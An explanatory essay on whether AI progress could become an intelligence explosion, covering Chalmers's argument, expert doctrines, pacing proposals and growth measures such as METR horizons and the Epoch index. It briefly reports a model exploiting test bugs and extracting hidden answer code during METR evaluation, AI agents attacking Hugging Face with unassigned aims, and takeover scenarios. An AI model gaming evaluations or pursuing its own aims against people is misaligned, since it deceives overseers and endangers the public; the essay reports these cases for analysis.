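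The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because a perfect copy of an average brain is still average. Machine learning, which produced all the leading models of 2026, is a much better candidate. Developers have improved these models year after year, and in mathematics the models have already gone past what the best people had managed. Of the three premises, the extension premise has gained the most support since 2010.

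The amplification premise is the hardest to defend. It relies on a proportionality thesis, according to which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, and each generation improves on the last by another 10%, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as those designers. But if each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain levels off at about 21%.

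Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is that small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing of importance. This shows that a little extra ability can matter a great deal when a problem is just within reach, but the next problem may be out of reach, and later improvements might be harder to find than earlier ones. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he doesn't find the argument from proportionality particularly strong.

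A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody. If people could train a superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive, the superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain probably sets a limit. Machines don't have that limit, but the parody shows that a feedback loop leads to an explosion only if the gains stay large.

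The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers accepts that an argument that works on one scale will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chess programs, for example, improve linearly on some measures and exponentially on others. He also shows that the argument needs only an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that increase along with it, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. Whether those other abilities would increase is an open question, though Chalmers finds it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

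### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by where they would act:

| Obstacle | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| Structural | Intelligence has an upper limit near the human level, people can't build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns diminish |
| Correlation | Machines get ever better at designing machines but not at much else that people care about |
| Situational defeater | A disaster, or a shortage of energy, money or other resources, stops the work |
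| Motivational defeater | People or machines don't want to build a successor, or somebody prevents them |

Only the last two are defeaters in his sense, because they stop people or machines from using an ability they have. Diminishing returns would instead mean that the ability never existed. This narrow definition keeps the argument from being trivially true, as it would be if "absent defeaters" meant that nothing prevents superintelligence.

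Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. Machines might decline to build successors because people designed them that way or because they saw that it wasn't in their interests. Governments might also ban the research. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not ban it, since a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

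His attempt to make sceptics say which premise they rejected only partly worked. Of the seven commentators he counted as wholehearted sceptics, only three engaged with the premises in detail.

### Four combinations

The table shows four ways to combine the beliefs. Each is coherent, though they are far from equally likely.

| Combination | How it could happen | Closest named holder | Where it departs from Chalmers |
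|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, then a plateau | Machines match or slightly exceed people, but each gain in design ability leads to a smaller one | Drew McDermott | Amplification, or extension if machines never pass the best people |
| Superintelligence over decades, without a break | AI improves steadily while trials, factories and institutions slow its effects, and people adapt | Robin Hanson, in part | At no premise; it denies that superintelligence must bring a break |
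| A singularity through enhanced or uploaded minds, with no AGI first | Drugs, genes, implants or simulated brains produce cleverer people, who design better enhancements | None clearly documented | Equivalence, which it replaces with a different starting point |
| All three in quick succession | AI takes over AI research soon after reaching the human level, and goes far beyond it within months or years | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Nowhere, but with years or months in place of decades |

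In one of the sceptical commentaries, as Chalmers reports it, the AI researcher McDermott accepts that there could be AI+ but sees little reason to think AI++ is possible, because no method of improvement works without limit. Chalmers replies that new methods can take over from old ones, and that greater speed and numbers might be enough for AI++ even if quality stalled. Hundreds of AI+ systems that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years would be about as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. That assumes a very large speed-up, of about 158 million times, but even a much smaller one would be hard to call a plateau. To be consistent, anyone who expects a plateau has to expect limits on the speed and number of machines as well as on how well they think, perhaps because computing power becomes too expensive.

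Hanson, the economist who found jumps in the growth rate of the world economy, is an imperfect example of the gradual view. According to Chalmers, Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be significant, since existing trends would lead to AI++ anyway. One such trend is the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade. Chalmers answers that this comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ but not AI++. Economic and cultural growth is more powerful, but he sees little reason to expect it to produce AI++ within centuries. Hanson's history of sudden jumps also allows for another one.

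Anyone who holds the gradual view could accept all of Chalmers's premises, because "soon after" can mean several decades. He uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, so their forecast would be a singularity by his definition. To deny that, they would have to argue that a change lasting half a century is not a break in history, and that dispute is as much about the meaning of the word as about the future.

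The route through human minds raises a similar problem. Chalmers counts a simulated brain as AI and a person with a clever enough brain implant as AI+, so only purely biological enhancement, such as drugs or genetic engineering, would bypass AI. He suspects that biological enhancement would be at best a first stage, since biological brains are slow and their structure may limit them. Vinge took the route through human minds seriously. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, but he also expects human-level AI long before his singularity. AI has since advanced so much faster than brain enhancement that enhancing human minds first now looks the least likely of the four orders of events.

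Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could soon follow AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his view that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". He thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in a few months, and that armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

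### Fast is not the same as good

None of these combinations implies that the outcome will be good or bad. Müller observes that people in this debate tend to be technophiles who expect rapid progress, but that some, like Kurzweil, focus on the benefits and others, like Bostrom, on the risks. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous has to assume that a more intelligent mind won't automatically be kinder, and the rate of AI progress can't settle whether that is true. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant have argued that greater rationality brings a better understanding of morality. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, by contrast, holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal.

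Morris's framework keeps these questions apart by rating a statement's valence, effectiveness and trajectory separately. Morris uses it to describe four stories about AI that are common in the United States:

| Story | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Examples Morris gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast | Andreessen, Altman, Amodei |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares |
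| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna, Marcus |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology" |

Trajectory covers the speed of technical progress, of adoption and of impact, which can differ. Morris gives the example of self-driving cars, which have better safety records than human drivers but have spread much more slowly than people predicted, because of public distrust, regulation and a lack of infrastructure. Someone could therefore expect AGI soon but expect ordinary life to change slowly.

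The framework classifies statements better than it classifies people. Morris lists essays by Altman and Amodei under Hype, but both men also signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and Morris discusses that statement under Doom. Holding both views isn't necessarily inconsistent. Somebody can expect either a wonderful outcome or a terrible one, and a single scale from negative to positive can't distinguish that view from a neutral one.

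Amadori and colleagues sort experts by what they expect AI to do to the balance of power:

- The **dominance doctrine** is that whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and gain a decisive advantage over everybody else.
- The **extinction doctrine** is that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and probably die out or lose its power permanently.
- The **replacement doctrine** is that AI will take over some or most human work without ending the existing economic and political order.

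People who hold the dominance doctrine largely agree with those who hold the extinction doctrine about how fast and how far AI will advance, but the two groups disagree about whether anyone can control it. The replacement doctrine is compatible with AGI, and even with machines doing nearly all the work, as long as there is still an economy and people take part in it as owners and consumers.

The dominance doctrine depends on a stronger assumption about growth than its holders sometimes admit. Suppose a rival is always one period behind the leader. If ability doubles every period, the leader always has twice the rival's ability. Under hyperbolic growth, the ratio keeps rising even though the delay stays the same. With the formula 10 ÷ (10 − t), the leader's ability is 1.2 times the rival's at period 5, twice the rival's at period 9 and 11 times the rival's at period 9.9. The doctrine therefore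 requires either faster-than-exponential growth or a constant lead large enough to win a war.

The doctrines matter because they suggest different policies. As Amadori and colleagues point out, a government that believed in dominance might take extreme measures to stop its rivals from building advanced AI, which a government that believed in replacement would see as unnecessary and provocative. Many experts also hedge between doctrines. Amodei, for example, has argued that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable advantage, which fits dominance. He has also put the risk of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10–25%, which overlaps with extinction. Amadori and colleagues see his optimistic essays as examples of replacement.

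### Accelerate, stop or pace

People who expect very powerful AI also disagree about what to do. Andreessen wants to speed up its development. Amadori and colleagues report his argument that even if AI replaced every existing job, prices would fall close to zero and demand for new products would create new kinds of work. However, he has also speculated that venture capital might be the last occupation left. He also argues on moral grounds that delaying AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

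That argument depends on its assumption about risk. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over eight billion. Even if AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused among people now alive if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. Andreessen's conclusion is reasonable if the danger is negligible or if delay wouldn't reduce it, but the number of deaths alone doesn't show that either is true.

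Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want AI development to stop. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as Morris describes it, argues that superintelligent systems would develop goals of their own, be able to defeat people in pursuing them, and be too complex to control. They put the probability of disaster close to 100%. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2023 that a pause would not be enough and that developers should shut everything down. Morris objects that the book relies on thought experiments about unlikely events. Thought experiments can show that a disaster is possible, but it is hard to see how they could show that it is nearly certain. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is better evidence that AI systems can pursue aims nobody gave them, although those agents were nowhere near able to defeat humanity.

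In July 2026 a large group of AI company employees took a position between these two. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that they worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing, so that slowing down is an option, but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown.

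Amodei had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now wrote most of the leading AI companies' software. He went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

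Amodei still rejects a complete stop, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. His fear of authoritarian states resembles the reasoning Chalmers heard at West Point. In Chalmers's terms, stopping is an attempt to create a permanent motivational defeater, and pacing is an attempt to create a partial one.

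Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Anthropic has started on some of this voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

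A fixed wait would matter most in the case that worries him. In Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many generations fit into four years because each takes half as long as the one before. If each generation also requires a 14-day wait, there can be at most 26 a year, however fast the machines work. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the maximum is four to six. This limit holds only if the rule covers every improvement that counts, and developers could still make progress with older models or by many small steps. The wait also does little to slow progress while each generation takes many months anyway.

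Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly on this point. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and Yudkowsky and Soares already believe that, at least for superintelligence. Both sides could learn from better forecasts of AI's speed how much time is left to make it safe, but not whether that is enough.

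## Is AI progress exponential?

Most forecasts of how fast AI will progress extend a trend, so it matters what the trend measures. There is good evidence that the inputs to AI, such as chips, money and better algorithms, have grown exponentially for years. It is much harder to tell whether AI's abilities have also grown exponentially, partly because there is no agreed unit of ability.

### Three growth rates multiplied together

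Genewein and colleagues get their estimate of effective compute from three trends:

| Input | Growth per year | Length of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | Six decades |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 times | About a decade |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | About a decade |

An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance. Researchers have tracked how much computing power it takes to match AlexNet, a state-of-the-art program for recognising images in 2012. Most of the reduction came from many small changes.

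Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, developers spend 2.5 times as many dollars, and each calculation achieves three times as much. Multiplying these gives a yearly growth factor of 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 to be cautious.

Growing tenfold a year for ten years gives a factor of ten billion, but small differences in the annual rate become huge over a decade. Without rounding the annual rate, the total is 32 billion. Epoch AI estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would make the total 33 trillion. So the ten-year figure gives only a very rough idea of the scale.

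Spending is the hardest of the three to keep up. If it kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would be nearly 100 times higher after five years and about 9,500 times higher after ten. A company that spends $10 billion a year now would by then have to spend $95 trillion a year, which is most of the world economy's annual output. Investment growth will therefore have to slow within the decade, whatever happens to the technology.

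If spending stayed level, the other two trends would together still give 4.5-fold growth a year. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume fourfold growth, which comes to about a millionfold over ten years. An AI job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost about $250,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. Prices have recently fallen even faster. In one study Genewein and colleagues cite, the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and in another by a factor of 13, although competition between companies explains some of that.

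What AI can do today will therefore probably become very cheap, even if AI never gets any better. That would be a big change, but a millionfold drop in the price of an ability would not make AI a million times more capable. More advanced models may also need much more computing for each task, which would offset some of the savings.

The two remaining trends may also depend on the spending, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments that need computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects a shortage of computing power in about 2028. He thinks it could slow AI more than he expects if progress in algorithms relies heavily on computing power. In that case, the figure of four times a year would be too optimistic.

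### How METR measures ability

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure growth in AI ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check.

To find out how hard a task is, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

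An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from a task's length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

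The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though it is easily misread as the time an AI can work without help. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR compares them with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day. Someone who knows the project well might need much less time.

METR first reported its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 of the models again. The last column of the table converts the newer doubling times into growth per year.

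| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The new figure for the period since 2019 still uses the original estimates for the three oldest models.)

All of these count as exponential growth, but a forecast based on the last row would soon differ greatly from one based on the first. The shrinking doubling times could mean that growth is faster than exponential, but they could also be partly noise, since the shorter periods contain fewer models. The trend also became steeper when the tasks changed, even though the models were the same. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

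### Running out of hard tasks

METR's main problem now is that the best models can do nearly every task in its test. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," according to Understanding AI. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

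Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests and in one case extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it ignored them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

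The trend may be more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how long it takes to double.

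But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people. Those people would have finished sooner, so the hardest tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than METR estimated.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR's staff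 found none of the tests the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A computer can check all of METR's original tasks, so the trend may have come from the area where AI improves most easily. METR has found similar exponential trends in other areas, though with very different time horizons. But it also found that AI did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

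### A measure that rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests, so it doesn't depend on any one set of tasks. It scores each model's ability and uses the results of models that were given several tests to estimate how hard each test is. Researchers can therefore compare an early model with a recent one even if the two were never given the same test.

The best models have improved linearly on this index. Epoch AI finds a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis also found that progress sped up, from about 8 points a year to 15, but put the change in April 2024, so its date is less certain than the change itself.

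On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter announced a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points more than GPT-6 Astra. The trend implied about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so a score that high would happen by chance about one time in twenty if the old trend still held. This is some evidence of faster progress, especially since GPT-6 Astra had also been above the trend. AI's growing help with research could be one cause, as Mowshowitz (2026) suspects in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

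The index's scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a site that charts it. Epoch AI chose 150 points for GPT-5 and 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap between two scores means something but their ratio doesn't. A model with 174 points can't be said to be 16% more able than one with 150. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about 12 points on this scale but was about 0.6 units on Epoch AI's original one.

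### The same progress on three scales

Ability can therefore appear to grow exponentially on METR's chart and linearly on Epoch AI's without contradiction. Suppose a model's 50% horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, an index adds 14 points for each eightfold increase in the horizon, and a test consists entirely of eight-hour tasks. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the odds of success equal the model's horizon divided by the task's length, so a model with an eight-hour horizon has even odds on each task.

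| Year | Horizon | Index | Score on the eight-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 100 | 11% |
| 1 | 8 hours | 114 | 50% |
| 2 | 64 hours | 128 | 89% |
| 3 | 512 hours | 142 | 98% |

All three columns describe the same models, but the horizon grows exponentially, the index rises in a straight line and the test score follows an S-curve. The index is linear because it is a logarithm of the horizon. The test score flattens because it cannot exceed 100%. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading tests often saturate within two years of release, and this would happen even if AI were improving as fast as ever.

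A model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as able as one with a one-hour horizon. Hours do seem a more natural unit than points, since two hours of work is twice as much as one. But doubling the horizon from one minute to two might take a much smaller improvement than doubling it from one month to two, or a much larger one. METR's curve shows how fast the horizon grows, and intelligence, if that means anything beyond such measures, could follow a different curve.

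A straight line on a logarithmic scale shows that one measure has grown at a steady percentage rate, which helps predict the same measure a little further ahead. It can't show that ability itself grows exponentially. A sudden change of pace is better evidence, because a sharp bend in a line stays a bend on any smooth scale. The speed-up in 2024 is therefore a firmer finding than the shape of the curve before or after it, as long as it wasn't an accident of which models and tests were available.

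Charts are also more informative when they measure something people care about directly, such as whether AI can finish a project that used to take a team a month, because the answer doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

### Tests and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the popular charts greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks. He compares horizons inferred from the Epoch index with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's for the same models. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam infers a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure comes to about 12 minutes.

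Some of this gap may arise because real work includes requests that nobody could carry out as written, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80%, however short the tasks. Naam's inferred horizons are also uncertain because they are well above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

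Naam's point about growth is more damaging. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If real work were simply 33 times harder than the tests, its horizon would be shorter but would double just as often. Four months is a short period, but if this continues, the exponential trend on the tests will be a poor guide to how quickly AI takes over real work.

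The index may have a similar weakness. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on it, yet neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong tested them. Epoch AI also warns, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check.

### The case for an S-curve

Theodore Modis, the physicist who fitted an S-curve to Kurzweil's milestones, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Growth that depends on a limited resource slows as it uses up the resource. On Modis's curve, important milestones come closest together at the midpoint and then spread out again, so change would slow after the fastest period in history instead of leading to a singularity.

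AI depends on several limited resources. Money is the clearest example, as the $95 trillion budget shows, but electricity sets a similar limit. If the energy needed for each calculation falls as fast as its price, electricity use grows in line with spending, multiplying by 2.5 each year. In five years, the successors to a data centre that uses one gigawatt today would use about 100 gigawatts, around a fifth of average US electricity use. After ten years, they would use more than twice as much electricity as the world does now.

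Chips are a limit because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a new factory takes years to build. Data may be less of a limit. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage of human writing fairly smoothly by training models on experience the models gain in simulations and the real world. They think the current pace could continue until at least the end of the decade, which would mean about a thousand times as much effective compute as today. They consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by then.

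None of these limits has to stop progress completely. If the Epoch index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, then a rise of 14 points a year while compute grows 11.25 times a year means about 13 points per tenfold increase. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year and the index would gain about 9 points a year, which is noticeably slower but still faster than before reasoning models. Progress would level off only if improvements in hardware and algorithms also ran out, or if each increase in effective compute brought smaller gains.

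Modis is right that growth which depends on a finite resource can't stay exponential forever. But he doesn't show where the ceiling is, and a ceiling far above human ability wouldn't prevent AGI or superintelligence. He once forecast that internet use would level off near 72%, and it has since passed that. METR gives the difficulty of finding the ceiling as one reason not to fit an S-curve to its horizons.

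Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's figures that flattens after June 2025, and it has already done badly. The top score on the Epoch index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, about 19 points a year. The index is a different measure, so this doesn't refute their curve directly. But the rise is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown since the middle of 2025, and if progress is going to level off, it probably hasn't started to yet.

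### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replies that new methods keep replacing old ones. As Fisher and Severini describe it, overall progress is "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before.

Reasoning models are a recent example. In 2024 the best models were gaining 6 points a year on the Epoch index. Developers then found they could train models to reason at length, and the rate more than doubled. A prediction of a plateau based on the limits of the older method would have been wrong.

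Still, reasoning models need chips and electricity, as their predecessors did. A new training method wouldn't end a shortage of either, though it might use them more efficiently. Modis could also argue that the whole cascade is part of a larger S-curve.

Kurzweil's reply can also be too convenient, because if AI stopped improving for five years, a believer could call it a pause between two S-curves. The claim is testable only if the believer says how long such a pause could last.

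### Signs of a bend

A logistic S-curve differs from an exponential even before the bend, because its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the rate is 10% lower than at the start, and at half the ceiling, where the curve is steepest, the rate is half its starting value.

Suppose METR's horizon is on an S-curve that began with a doubling time of 131 days:

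| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at the current rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 132 days |
| 10% | 146 days |
| 20% | 164 days |
| 50% | 262 days |

METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, so a slowdown would be hard to distinguish from noise until the horizon had reached about a fifth of its ceiling. The horizon would then take about nine months to reach the steepest point of its curve. In practice the warning would probably be shorter, since researchers would have to estimate the new doubling time from only a few recent models.

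The most useful evidence of a slowdown would be doubling times that get steadily longer on tests that still contain many tasks too hard for any model. A slowdown on a nearly saturated test is weak evidence. The case would be stronger if the slowdown appeared in several measures at once, including real work inside companies, while developers were still increasing their effective compute as fast as before. This would suggest that more computing power was bringing smaller gains. If effective compute also slowed, the cause might only be a shortage of money or chips, and progress could speed up again once it ended.

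Rising costs per improvement could be an earlier warning of a slowdown. If the horizon kept doubling on schedule but each doubling required a much bigger increase in spending than the last, the trend would look steady until the money ran out. Falling costs per doubling would support the belief that exponential growth will continue, as would a new method that began to produce gains before the present one had slowed.

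## Would AI that does AI research make progress speed up?

People did nearly all the research behind the trends in chips, algorithms and test scores. If AI takes over that research, progress might keep getting faster, or it might jump once and then settle down. Whether AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence depends on which of these happens, as do most versions of the singularity.

I. J. Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

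When Good wrote "unquestionably", he assumed that the machines' ability would grow faster than the difficulty of improving them further. Economists have a standard model of research that includes both.

### The feedback loop as an equation

In the version of the model that suits AI, A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and L is research effort:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

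The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency rises, and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

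growth rate = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L grows in proportion to A, because chips that do twice as much AI work can run twice as many artificial researchers. With units that make L equal to A, the equation becomes:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as A does and progress speeds up. If the ratio is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If it is below 1, growth slows down, though it never quite stops. (This is Ord's general growth equation again, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β.)

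Suppose efficiency has just doubled, so there are twice as many artificial researchers. Progress then speeds up if maintaining the same percentage growth takes less than twice the earlier research effort, and slows down if it takes more.

The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | β = 1.3 (ratio 0.77) | β = 1 (ratio 1) | β = 0.8 (ratio 1.25) |
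|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 14.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 18.2 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 6th | 33.9 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 10th | 78.0 | 12 | 3.4 |
| All ten together | 363 | 120 | 70 |

With β at 1.3, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes 30 years. With β at 0.8, each doubling takes about 13% less time, and the same improvement takes under six years. However many doublings one adds, the times in the last column never total more than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.871), or about 93 months, and the formula gives an infinite value at that point.

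No real system would get anywhere near that point. The 31st doubling would come after a billionfold improvement and take less than six days, far less time than developers need to train a leading model. Any task also takes some minimum amount of computation, so software can't become more efficient forever. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to bend the curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity, but say nobody knows when the limits would take effect. The model is more useful for judging the first few doublings.

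### Estimating the ratio

One can estimate λ/β from past data if growth has been steady. For the growth rate to stay constant, effort must rise just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. If efficiency doubled twice each time effort doubled once, the ratio would be 2.

For AI, the answer depends heavily on what counts as effort. If the efficiency of algorithms triples every year, as estimated, and the number of researchers grows by 50% a year, the ratio is about 2.7, well into the range where progress accelerates. But researchers also use computing power for experiments. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that goes into the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If effort grew at that rate, the ratio would be about 0.8 and progress would slow down. Each calculation attributes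 all of the improvement in algorithms to a single input, researchers in the first and computing power in the second.

Researchers at Epoch AI tried to estimate this ratio more carefully in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024). They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. The estimates are on opposite sides of 1, and neither comes from research on general-purpose models.

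The best-known case for a software explosion comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, software progress could accelerate without any new chips. A company could install a better algorithm on machines it already owns, without waiting for anyone to build a factory, and then use the improved systems to develop the next algorithm.

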